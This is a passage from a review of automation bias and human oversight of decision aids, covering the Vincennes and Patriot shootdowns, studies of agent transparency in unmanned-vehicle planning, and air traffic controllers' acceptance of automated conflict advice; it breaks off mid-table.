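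### How the false report spread

The correct altitude was available throughout. The radio operators who warned the aircraft to turn away gave its altitude as 7,000, then 9,000, then 10,000 feet, matching the system each time. The captain's chief adviser on air threats could have read the altitude on the console in front of him. Instead, he accepted the coordinator's report and told the captain that the aircraft was descending fast towards the ship. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified about the men who had reported the descent. His job required him to know the altitude, so his not knowing it was a failure of team situation awareness, even though his console displayed it.

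Several things made checking less likely. According to Fogarty's description, the console showed altitude but not rate of climb, so an operator had to remember one reading and compare it with the next. The captain, Will Rogers, did not usually read his own console because he thought the operators were better trained for it, and he was concentrating on the gunboats. His adviser was also handling radio reports on both the air and surface fighting. The ship had reorganised its watch for the Gulf, so the officer who would normally have coordinated the air picture worked largely as a console operator. That officer was inexperienced, and Crist thought the change had removed a double check.

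The false report was also repeated more often than the correct one. The officer who suggested that the aircraft was commercial called this out once, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it. The coordinator used every gap on a crowded voice circuit to update the others, and was reportedly yelling towards the end.

Three other crew members supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his own review that it was unclear whether they had reached this conclusion independently. The aircraft's Mode III code was 6760, but two operators remembered it as 6675, and the ship's written report gave the same wrong number. People who misread their screens separately would be unlikely to arrive at the same four digits, so the error may have spread from one person to another. Someone who heard four colleagues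 agree that the aircraft was descending could likewise have mistaken one observation for four.

About 18 miles away, the crew of the frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft. Two crew members recalled identifying it as a civilian flight and telling their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing this. The captain judged that the aircraft was no threat to his ship, based on how far away it would pass, an F-14's limited ability to attack ships and the absence of radar emissions. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading towards him.

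### The Navy's explanation and its critics

Fogarty asked for a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's medical corps because the testimony did not match the tapes. They arrived after the hearings had closed. Based on their advice, he concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. Once the coordinator was convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, he appears to have made the evidence fit what he expected an attacking fighter to do. The investigators called this "scenario fulfillment".

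This explains why a mistaken belief might survive contrary evidence, but it explains less well why so many others accepted the belief. The doctors' diagnosis is also hard to test, because the coordinator could simply have made a reading error.

The reviewers disagreed about how much individuals were to blame. Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action, but Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-threat adviser for passing on information without checking it. Crowe argued that nobody can double-check every report in battle, and the Secretary of Defense had the letter withdrawn.

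Crowe, Crist and Fogarty also disagreed about whether the errors changed the outcome. Crowe thought they probably did not. Without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been an "unidentified assumed hostile" that was heading for the ship and ignoring its warnings, and the captain had less than five minutes to deal with it. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that if the captain had relied only on the system's data, he might not have fired. Fogarty also considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, so it is hard to treat a false altitude as a minor error.

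Fogarty concluded that Aegis functioned as designed, but this does not establish that the design was good. He recommended that the IFF indicator follow the selected aircraft automatically and that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens. Crowe wanted further work on the displays to help a captain separate crucial information from the rest. The investigation therefore did not blame the crew alone, since the misidentification began when the IFF indicator was checking for signals in the wrong place.

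The false account also spread beyond the ship. That afternoon, the Vincennes crew reported in writing that they had shot down an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet. Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and was outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his statements with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted them on speed, altitude and route.

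### The Tornado and the missile symbol

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, its main task was to intercept ballistic missiles. Batteries could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions.

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery shot it down, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot computer classified tracks by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent, and the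 battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them.

The Patriot crew checked the computer's classification by sending an IFF query. They got no answer, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without giving any warning in the cockpit. A reply could have exposed the error, but the absence of one was already among the reasons for the classification, so it added little independent evidence that the target was a missile.

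The battery had other possible sources of information, but each was limited:

- The encrypted form of IFF, Mode 4, was working at the battery, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted Mode 1 used by all coalition aircraft. The inquiry considered this a contributory factor, although a power failure that disabled the whole transponder would also have prevented a Mode 1 reply.
- Battalion headquarters had a wider view of the airspace. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.
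- More time might have helped. The computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The crew had about one minute to decide. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to the aircraft's destruction at three minutes. The figures need not conflict, since the longer period includes time after the decision.

Waiting would have been dangerous if the symbol had been right. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused more on generic threats than on threats particular to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The contributory factors listed by the inquiry included this training, the battery's isolation, the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the return routes and the faulty transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)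 reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense".

### The F/A-18 and the odds of a false alarm

In April 2003, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Patriot had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined this accident and the Tornado shootdown. Its full report is classified, and the public summary does not describe what the F/A-18 battery's crew checked or how long they had to decide. The case therefore confirms that a second type of misclassification led to a shootdown, but much less is known about the operators' reasoning than in the Tornado case.

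The board found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust the software. This would suit a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy flights at about 4,000 to 1.

With a ratio like that, even very accurate software can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it recognised all nine missiles but mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms, so roughly 30 per cent of its missile symbols would be wrong. If it mistook one sortie in 1,000, it would raise 41 false alarms and more than 80 per cent of the symbols would be wrong, even though it classified 99.9 per cent of friendly flights correctly. These rates are invented, and several batteries may observe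 the same flight, but the example shows why a crew's experience of accurate software is a poor guide to whether the next missile symbol is real.

The Patriot batteries actually engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft. The board judged the missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties, but it still recommended more operator oversight and control, supported by changes to the software, displays and training. It also found that Mode IV IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that the links between air defence systems were too weak to give everyone a common picture.

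These recommendations depend on one another. An operator who has to approve each launch but sees only the computer's classification and the same missing IFF reply has little basis for refusing. The British inquiry thought the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft if it had had a better view of the wider operation.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) discusses how armed forces should use automated and nearly autonomous systems. It draws on John Hawley's more than 35 years of work with Patriot and similar systems as an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory. The Center for a New American Security, the think tank that published the report, presented it as a set of lessons from earlier attempts to integrate people and machines (CNAS, 2017). Patriot is a useful precedent because its operators remained formally responsible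 for decisions that the software had largely prepared.

### Opposite errors

The Vincennes crew's understanding contradicted correct data from their system, whereas the Patriot crews accepted an incorrect classification from theirs. Telling operators to trust the machine more might have saved Flight 655, but the Patriot crews had already been trained to trust their system.

The altitude on the Vincennes consoles was a measurement, while "F-14" was the crew's interpretation. On the Patriot display, "anti-radiation missile" was an interpretation made by software. In both cases, the decision to fire started from the label, but operators needed to return to the measurements behind it and ask what else could explain them.

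The crews also treated silence as a sign of danger. Vincennes warned the airliner repeatedly on two distress frequencies, but Fogarty thought its pilots were probably not listening to the civilian one because they were busy with the climb and air traffic control. He also found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. The Tornado's crew did not know that their transponder was failing to reply, and neither aircrew knew that their silence made them look hostile.

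### Detecting hostile intentions in the laboratory

In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) used a simplified naval task to measure how often people would have done better without the automated aid, which accident investigations cannot show. They recruited 128 people online and excluded two for inattention. Each participant worked alone, so the "team" was one person and an automated aid.

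Participants steered a ship on a screen that showed six other ships. One of the six was hostile and either hunted the participant's ship by approaching it or shadowed it by copying its movements. The other five moved towards hidden destinations or patrolled the area. About a quarter of all the ships' moves were random, so a single suspicious move was weak evidence. Participants made between five and 35 moves before naming the hostile ship and its behaviour.

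The participants completed eight trials without the aid, 16 with it and two more without it. From the sixth move, the aid highlighted the ship whose movements best matched hunting or shadowing. Its accuracy improved as the moves accumulated and averaged 87 per cent. With the aid, the participants' accuracy rose from roughly 50 to 75 per cent, which was still lower than the aid's own. The number of moves they needed fell from about 20 to 16.

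The size of that shortfall is slightly uncertain, because Patton and colleagues define a correct answer as naming both the ship and its behaviour, while the aid's 87 per cent apparently refers only to highlighting the right ship. Participants who chose the right ship also named its behaviour correctly 93 per cent of the time. If only the choice of ship counted, they would have been right in about 81 per cent of trials, six points below the aid instead of twelve.

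Participants followed the aid in 87 per cent of all trials and in 71 per cent of those where it was wrong. These averages imply that they followed it in about 89 per cent of the trials where it was right. In 100 typical trials, they would therefore reject about nine correct recommendations and four wrong ones. They were somewhat better than chance at choosing when to disagree, but because the aid was usually right, they lost more correct answers by disagreeing than they could gain.

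Half of the participants also saw a reason for each recommendation, for example that Ship 2 had shadowed them for 13 of the last 15 moves. They trusted the aid slightly more than the group without reasons, rating it 5.49 out of 7 compared with 5.03, but they were no more accurate. They followed 74 per cent of its wrong recommendations and the other group followed 68 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. They probably read the first explanation, because they paused longer when it appeared.

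Patton and colleagues suggest that keeping track of the ships left participants little mental capacity for using the explanations, or that they could already recognise a ship's behaviour once the aid had drawn attention to it. The explanation also came from the same count of moves as the recommendation, so if a patrolling ship happened to move in parallel with the participant, the aid could highlight it and accurately report the matching moves. Changing course to see whether the ship followed was a better check, though every extra move took time.

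When the researchers removed the aid, participants did worse than they had in the first eight trials, so using it had not taught them to do the task. The size of the decline is uncertain because there were only two trials at the end. The task was also easier than air defence in one respect, because participants knew that exactly one of the six ships was hostile. The crews on Vincennes and at the Patriot batteries had to consider that there might be no attacker.

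## Operators of several unmanned vehicles and a planning agent that shows its reasoning

In the naval task, the explanation repeated the count of moves behind the recommendation, and participants were no more accurate with it. Researchers working on unmanned vehicles have examined more systematically which parts of an aid's reasoning an operator needs to see. Armed forces want one person to supervise several vehicles at once, but *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier studies in which operators found three or more hard to manage. A planning agent is an aid that works out which vehicles to send and what each should do. The operator then has to judge a plan that depends on the speed, fuel, sensors and surroundings of several vehicles.

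### What the agent shows at each level

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model that is now common in military research. Writing for the US Army Research Laboratory, they took Endsley's three levels of situation awareness as a pattern for three levels of information about the agent:

- Level 1 is what the agent is doing: its current state, its goal and the action it proposes.
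- Level 2 is why: its reasoning and the constraints it took into account, such as fuel or terrain.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain these predictions are.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) quotes messages from an experiment in which an agent planned how an aircraft called Hawk and a ground vehicle called Panther would search for a man. The table paraphrases these messages. Its Level 1 message and last column were added for illustration.

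| Level | What the agent shows | What the operator could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan A: send Hawk and Panther to search for the man | Whether the commander wants these vehicles used for this |
| 2 | Hawk is the fastest aircraft, Panther can avoid pedestrians, and both suit a search in poor visibility | Whether speed matters most in this mission |
| 3, projection | Hawk will arrive first, and Panther will move quickly along the base road | Whether the base road is open |
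| 3, uncertainty | The length of the search is uncertain, and the plan assumes a short one | Whether the vehicles have enough fuel for a long one |

Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues' levels are separate kinds of information. An operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome.

Every addition gives the operator more to read, so Chen and colleagues favour graphics. They adopt Kilgore and Voshell's suggestion that a vehicle's icon should be larger the sooner it can arrive and more solid the better its equipment suits the task. An operator who wonders why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle can then see at a glance, from its faint icon, that its equipment is poorly suited to the task.

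Uncertainty is harder to display. A rise in the probability of success from 95 to 99 per cent looks small, although the odds improve from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest ranges or graphics instead of bare probabilities. They also advise designers of military displays to give the chance of success rather than failure, because people take greater risks when they think in terms of losses. A drawback is that if the wording alone changes the operator's decision, it does so whether the plan is right or wrong.

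Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to always increase trust, because operators who can see that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. However, an operator who rejects a wrong plan can still replace it with another wrong one.

### Eight missions and three wrong plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues tested the model with participants who commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent offered two plans and recommended one. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, or 24 decisions, with a different level of transparency in each block.

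The agent's recommendation was wrong in three of the eight missions in every block, each time because its calculation did not include outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. According to Bhaskara, participants received four messages before each mission, two of which were relevant. They could therefore catch the agent's errors by using information it had left out.

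At the lowest level, participants saw only the basic plan. The middle level added the agent's reasons, including the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic. The highest level also showed uncertainty. For example, if the effect of fog on speed was unknown, the display stated this in a line of text and made the corresponding wedge of the wheel transparent.

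Participants accepted 87 per cent of the correct recommendations when they saw the agent's reasons and 89 per cent when they also saw its uncertainty. Bhaskara does not count this as a difference. She reports that adding the reasons raised acceptance by 11 per cent. If she means percentage points, participants accepted about 76 per cent when they saw only the plan.

Mercado and colleagues report that performance, trust and perceived usability increased with transparency, while workload and response time did not. Earlier research had found that operators performed better with more transparency but worked harder and took longer.

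An operator who always took the recommended plan would be right in five missions out of eight. An operator who accepted 87 per cent of the right plans would get 4.35 of those five missions right, and would have to reject at least 22 per cent of the wrong plans to do as well as the agent. An operator who accepted only 76 per cent of the right plans would have to reject at least 40 per cent of the wrong ones. These figures assume that the second plan was right whenever the first was wrong. By raising acceptance of right plans, showing the reasons made it easier for the team to outperform the agent, even without any improvement in catching errors.

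The human check had a better chance of working in this experiment than at the Patriot batteries, for two reasons. The operator had relevant information that the agent lacked, whereas the Patriot crew's IFF query only repeated evidence that the computer had already used. The agent was also wrong in 37.5 per cent of missions, which gave participants good reason to look closely at every plan. Operators of a more reliable agent would have less reason to do so.

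### Separating projection from uncertainty

The example of using Hawk and Panther to search for the man comes from a follow-up by Stowers and colleagues, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016). All participants saw the plan and the reasons for it. One version of the display added each plan's projected success in terms of time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. The fullest version also showed what was uncertain and the assumptions the agent made to deal with it.

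When the planning agent shows its assumption, the operator can dispute that specific point. An operator who knows that the man is hiding can see why a plan based on a short search may fail. In Layton's flight-planning experiment, by contrast, the computer treated the forecast as certain and did not show pilots this assumption.

According to Bhaskara, participants accepted the fewest correct plans when they saw only the reasons and the most when they saw everything. Stowers and colleagues gave no statistics for this comparison, so chance may explain it. They reported that performance improved, although the display seemed less usable once it showed uncertainty. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, later studied the effects of transparency in a base-defence task with a team of different vehicles. Other researchers cite that work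 as evidence that transparency can improve decisions without slowing them or increasing workload.

These experiments measured decisions. By Bhaskara's count, only one of the five studies she reviewed measured situation awareness. In it, Selkowitz and colleagues asked participants to monitor a robot accompanying an infantry squad. When the robot met an obstacle and reacted, the researchers tested participants' awareness with SAGAT. Participants were more aware of the situation when the display included the robot's reasons and predicted outcomes, but not when it also included uncertainty. They had no plan to accept or reject, so the experiment cannot show whether greater awareness would have led to better decisions.

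The effects on trust were inconsistent. Bhaskara reports that trust rose in Mercado's experiment only when the display showed uncertainty, while in Selkowitz's it rose when the display gave the agent's reasons but no further when it also showed uncertainty. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, also found no further rise when they added uncertainty. Higher trust is also hard to interpret. Mercado's agent was wrong equally often at every level of transparency, so participants who trusted it more at the highest level were not responding to better accuracy.

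### A time stamp that made decisions worse

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) found in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* that an extra piece of information could do harm. Their participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles while an agent recommended route changes, some of them wrong. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third saw the reason and the age of the report, such as one hour.

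In the first of two experiments, participants had information about the convoy's current route but not about the suggested alternative. Showing them the agent's reason for its recommendation reduced complacency, which the researchers measured by how often participants accepted wrong recommendations. Adding the age of the report encouraged complacency again, lowered performance, and made participants' trust match the agent's reliability less well.

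The age of a report helps only someone who can work out what it implies. Fog reported an hour ago may have lifted or spread, and participants who knew nothing about the alternative route had little to help them decide. Wright and colleagues attribute the harm to this ambiguity. Unable to settle the question, some participants apparently left the decision to the agent.

Participants in the second experiment had information about both routes. The agent's reasons had little effect on their complacency, and differences between individuals may have mattered more. Wright and colleagues suggest that giving operators more information about the task can offset some of the harm from ambiguous explanations. Comparing two separate experiments gives weaker evidence than comparing conditions within one, but the result fits the idea that reasons are a poor substitute for raw data.

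Bhaskara cites another study by Wright and colleagues in which additional information lowered performance. Participants chose routes for a simulated team of soldiers on foot, and the fullest display included a graph of how each choice would affect the resources needed for the mission. Level 3 calls for this kind of projection. Whether additional information helps seems to depend on the task and the form of the display as well as the level.

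### More right plans accepted, no more wrong ones rejected

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a larger experiment, in which 131 undergraduates each chose between two vehicles for 200 missions. They had up to 25 seconds per mission to compare the vehicles on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect them. The screen showed a percentage weight for each criterion and a map of conditions, such as rain, that could change a vehicle's scores. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time.

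In half of the missions, the aid showed only how it had ranked the criteria by importance. In the other half, it also showed its calculation as a bar graph of the vehicles' scores, with symbols above each bar for the conditions it had included. If it had left out rain on a vehicle's path, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not above that vehicle's bar. In other cases, it included the right condition but miscalculated its effect. Students could find either error by comparing the graph with the map and its messages.

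With the fuller display, students accepted more correct recommendations, made correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload, but they did not reject more wrong recommendations. The researchers call this a greater bias towards agreeing with the aid, but the statistic they use rises whenever people agree more often, even if every additional agreement is correct. In this experiment, transparency reduced under-reliance, while over-reliance stayed about the same.

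A possible reason is that rejecting a wrong recommendation took more work than accepting a right one. A student could accept a recommendation after reading the graph and finding it convincing, but rejecting one often required noticing that a symbol was missing, which meant going back to the map. Students who treated the graph as a summary of the map would have decided faster and missed the same errors as before.

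The researchers discuss two earlier experiments that suggest when such checking fails. Gegoff and colleagues told participants in advance how reliable the aid would be. Greater transparency helped participants reject wrong recommendations when the aid was less reliable, but not when it was highly reliable. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, greater transparency made people reject fewer wrong recommendations and made them worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. A detailed explanation can therefore increase over-reliance, though it did not among the 131 students.

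About half of the students also saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation. They had learned that "highly confident" meant a 90 per cent chance of being right and "somewhat confident" a 60 per cent chance. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its wrong recommendations but also more of its right ones. On average, they were no more accurate than students without this information.

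McGuirl and Sarter had obtained a better result with pilots facing in-flight icing, who were less prone to automation bias when a display showed the aid's changing confidence. But the pilots' aid was right only 25 per cent of the time when its confidence was low, so a pilot could improve simply by rejecting all low-confidence advice. The students could not improve this way, because their aid was right more often than not even when it was only somewhat confident.

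### An aerial view that contradicts the vehicle on the ground

Operators may also have to deal with two machines that disagree. In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Andersson and Othman (2026) studied a ground vehicle delivering supplies while an unmanned aircraft flew ahead of it. The aircraft gives the operator early warning of obstacles, but the road may change before the vehicle arrives. If the aerial view differs from the vehicle's sensor readings, one of them may be wrong, or both may have been right at different times.

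The 33 participants watched videos of simulated journeys. In one condition, the vehicle prompted the operator to decide whether to take control, and in the other it operated without the operator's input. The aerial information conflicted with the vehicle's sensor data in half of the cases. Andersson and Othman recorded the participants' decisions and used eye-tracking glasses to measure how much they looked at the aerial view.

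Participants were more likely to take manual control when the aerial information conflicted with the vehicle's, but they did not take significantly longer to decide. They still valued the aerial view for its overview despite the frequent conflicts, and their estimates of how much they relied on it closely matched the eye-tracking data. Those who drove often or had a strong sense of direction tended to take longer and to be more confident in their own judgement when the sources conflicted.

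Participants' taking control more often shows that they responded to the conflict, but it does not show that they resolved it correctly. If an obstacle in the aerial view has since moved, the vehicle's current data may be more reliable. The lack of a significant delay is also hard to interpret in a group of 33. Participants may have compared the two views quickly, or they may have treated any disagreement as a reason to intervene.

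Andersson and Othman propose helping operators recognise outdated information with a replay of what the aircraft saw and an indicator of the time between the aerial view and the vehicle's arrival. Wright's convoy experiment is a reason to test the indicator first, since participants there made worse decisions when they were shown the age of a report. The replay might help by letting operators compare the earlier view with the vehicle's current one. Participants in Wright's first experiment had no such comparison for the alternative route.

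Being asked to decide made participants feel more responsible without a matching increase in mental workload. Skitka had found that students who felt they could hand responsibility to an aid made more errors. Asking operators to decide might therefore encourage them to check the aid's solution, although Andersson and Othman did not set out to test this.

### What the agent needs to know about the operator

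Mercado's participants could see more of the agent's reasoning at each higher level of transparency, but the agent still lacked the commander's intent. The agent and the operator both need to know a mission's goal, so their shared awareness was incomplete in every mission where this information mattered. Transparency gave the operator a better chance to notice the gap, but to close it, the operator would have had to give the agent the missing information.

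Bhaskara describes a model by Lyons (2013) that calls for a robot to show people its purpose, task, method of analysis and view of the surroundings. The robot should also show what it has registered about the people: who is responsible for which task, and whether the operator is overloaded, distressed or tired. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2017) briefly describes a similar addition to the three-level model, called teamwork transparency.

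A planning agent needs the operator's goals and priorities, and any relevant facts that only the operator has received. Information about roles and fatigue would not have corrected the wrong plans in Mercado's missions. An agent can estimate an operator's workload accurately and still send the wrong vehicle because it has no record of what the commander wants.

Some of these systems had part of that information. The students and their aid used the same weights for speed, fuel and detectability, but the experimenters had set those weights. In the IMPACT project, for which Chen and colleagues proposed displays, an operator can call a "play", a prepared manoeuvre with a short name, and the software works out a plan for it. The play's name identifies what the operator wants done, though not necessarily why. Chen and colleagues also describe a squad robot that would report what information it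 lacked, such as the signal strength along a route, so that the operator could confirm it. None of these agents, as described, had a model of what the operator had noticed or understood.

Midwood (2026), in *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, proposes two programs. The first would estimate a pilot's workload, fatigue and attention from physiological and behavioural data. The second would combine those estimates with the mission and the state of the aircraft to recommend actions. The pilot would supply the intent, and the second program would prompt the pilot to clarify it when it was ambiguous. It makes sense to leave intent to the pilot because bodily signals are a poor guide even to a person's condition, let alone to intent. Heart rate, as Midwood notes, can reflect several different processes.

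The framework is a proposal without experimental results. Midwood predicts that showing pilots how certain the system is, and separating its estimates from its recommendations, will help them rely on it appropriately. Confidence labels did not help the students overall, which is a reason for caution about the first part of that prediction, although the students' task was far simpler than flying a fighter.

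Giving the agent the operator's intent would prevent errors like those in Mercado's experiment, but it would also make the operator's check less independent. Suppose an operator misreads the commander's order and enters the mistaken version. The agent will produce a plan that fits the mistake, so the plan will agree with the operator's own assessment. To catch the error, someone would have to compare the plan with the original order.

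## Air traffic controllers and advice that matches or departs from their own solutions

Researchers in air traffic control have gone beyond giving an aid the operator's goals and have built advice from operators' own past solutions, to test whether people accept a machine more readily when it solves problems the way they do. This mattered in practice because controllers' reluctance had thwarted several earlier attempts to introduce automated aids. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) defines the title term as the degree to which an aid's apparent problem-solving style matches the operator's.

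### A conflict and its safe solutions

An en-route controller handles aircraft that are mostly cruising and keeps them at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two aircraft are in conflict if they will come closer than this unless someone acts. The controller can turn one or both aircraft left or right, by a few degrees or many, or change a speed or altitude. An aid for this task proposes one of these manoeuvres, such as turning the northern aircraft 15 degrees right so that it passes behind the other. The radar picture stays in view.

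Many manoeuvres can usually resolve a conflict between two aircraft, and competent controllers choose different ones. A controller may prefer a longer detour because it leaves a wider margin or keeps some airspace free for a third aircraft.

The solution space diagram, a prototype from Delft University of Technology, shows which manoeuvres are safe. When the controller selects an aircraft, the diagram appears as a ring around it. Direction from the centre represents heading, and distance from the centre represents speed. Coloured zones mark the combinations of heading and speed that would bring the aircraft too close to another.

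To find these zones for aircraft A, the computer subtracts the velocity of each nearby aircraft B at the same altitude from A's velocity to get A's motion relative to B. A's heading and speed are in the no-go zone if that motion would bring A within five nautical miles of B. This happens when the relative motion points within arcsin(5/d) of the straight line from A to B, where d is the distance between them in nautical miles. The angle is about 7 degrees to either side at 40 miles and 30 degrees at 10 miles, so a controller who waits has fewer safe manoeuvres left. Over all the speeds A could fly, the zone is triangular.

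The diagram makes proposed solutions easy to check but does not propose any itself. The controller can quickly see whether the advised heading lies in a clear part of the ring and which other headings would also work. The diagram cannot reveal an error in the radar data, because it and the advice both depend on the same positions and speeds.

### Disguised replays

The MUFASA project studied whether controllers would accept automation that solved problems exactly as they did. No such program existed, so the researchers replayed the controllers' own solutions and said a machine had produced them.

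Sixteen controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland first solved conflicts by hand in two-minute simulations. The researchers had rotated each traffic scene to several angles and renamed its entry and exit points, so that controllers could face the same problem repeatedly without noticing. About three weeks later, the controllers came back and used what they believed was an automated aid. Half of its advice repeated the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half repeated a colleague's different but also safe solution. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each proposal, and could then implement a solution of their own. Afterwards, they said they had not recognised the replays.

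The controllers accepted 192 of 256 of their own solutions (75.0 per cent) and 145 of 256 of their colleagues' (56.6 per cent). They also responded faster to their own, in 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9. Both differences were statistically significant.

The controllers thus rejected their own solutions 64 times, though TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a web page about the follow-up project, gives the figure as 61. Either figure is more than a third of the 175 rejections in the experiment. If the replays represented each controller's style faithfully, these rejections cannot have come from a clash between that style and somebody else's.

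Rejecting advice is not necessarily a sign of vigilance. The researchers had told the controllers that every proposal would solve the conflict, though it might not be the best solution. A controller who rejected a replay had therefore not caught a dangerous error. The controller had not necessarily relied on the aid too little either, because the replacement solution may have been just as good. Since every proposal was presented as workable, the acceptance rates also cannot show how often controllers would accept wrong advice.

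Controllers accepted advice more often in heavy traffic (74.6 per cent) than in light traffic (57.0 per cent). Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. In the debriefing, several said that the display tended to "drive" them in busy periods and that they cut short their own assessment. However, the heavy-traffic and light-traffic scenes contained different conflicts, which may explain some of the gap. The simulation ran at four times normal speed, which made the work more hurried than real control, and kept all aircraft at one altitude, which made it simpler.

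### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, a follow-up with 14 Swedish controllers, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested three explanations: that controllers solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next, that they distrust automation as a source, and that the display did not let them understand the advice. The first explanation had the most support.

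Each controller solved one disguised conflict four times. Their solutions were more consistent in overall plan than in detail. Eleven of the 14 always sent the first aircraft they turned to the same side of the other, seven behind it and four in front, but only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. A controller may therefore have a stable plan, such as passing behind, and carry it out with whichever aircraft is convenient. A replay specifies the aircraft, direction and angle, so it can miss the part of the solution the controller cares about.

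The replays in MUFASA may also have been less faithful to controllers' own solutions than Westin's thesis suggests. The thesis describes them as exact, whereas the later paper describes a mixture of exact copies and averages over several of a controller's solutions. An average of two good solutions may be one the controller would never choose.

To test for distrust, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some advice came from a human controller and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 proposals, so their decisions could not show whether they preferred either source. In questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer and closer to their own, although the two sets were identical. Two reported accepting advice they disagreed with, and one explained that he or she "had no reason to distrust them".

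The participants accepted nearly all the advice, including proposals they disliked. This did no harm because the advice was safe, but people who do this are less likely to stop an unsafe proposal. Five people in a simulation are too few to show how common this habit is among experienced controllers.

The remaining nine participants, all trainees, used two versions of the diagram, one showing safe headings only at the aircraft's current speed and the other showing the full triangles. They said the triangles made the reasoning behind a solution much easier to understand, but they accepted advice equally often with either version. As in MUFASA, they accepted more of the advice that matched their own style (78 per cent) than of the rest (67 per cent), but the difference was not statistically significant.

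### Personal, group and optimised advice

In 2022, the MAHALO project replaced the replays with computer models. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report an experiment with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. They excluded two because of faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Most were far more experienced than the Irish controllers; the average was 21 years in Italy and 16.5 in Sweden.

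Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, six versions of each of six scenes. The researchers then prepared three kinds of advice:

- Group advice came from a neural network trained on the controllers' combined solutions. It took images of the solution space diagram as input and predicted which aircraft the controllers would turn and by how much, in steps of about five degrees.
- Personal advice was supposed to match the individual. Six solutions per scene were too few to train a stable network for each controller, so the researchers looked for consistent patterns in each person's repeated solutions and constructed the personal models from these without machine learning.
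- Optimised advice ignored what controllers preferred. An algorithm treated other aircraft as repelling and the destination as attracting. A second program learned by trial and error how far ahead the algorithm should look and how much separation it should seek, so as to avoid conflicts with the smallest detour.

The experiment combined these three kinds of advice with three displays. The first showed only a line for the advised heading. The second added the solution space diagram, and the third also added a one-sentence explanation that included the intended distance between the two aircraft. Every controller saw all nine combinations for each of two conflicts.

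Controllers could accept the advice, change the heading by a few degrees, or make larger changes such as turning the aircraft the other way. Only the Swedish controllers could reject the advice and work with the other aircraft.

| Conflict | Separation sought by the optimised advice (nautical miles) | How controllers tended to respond | Agreement ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
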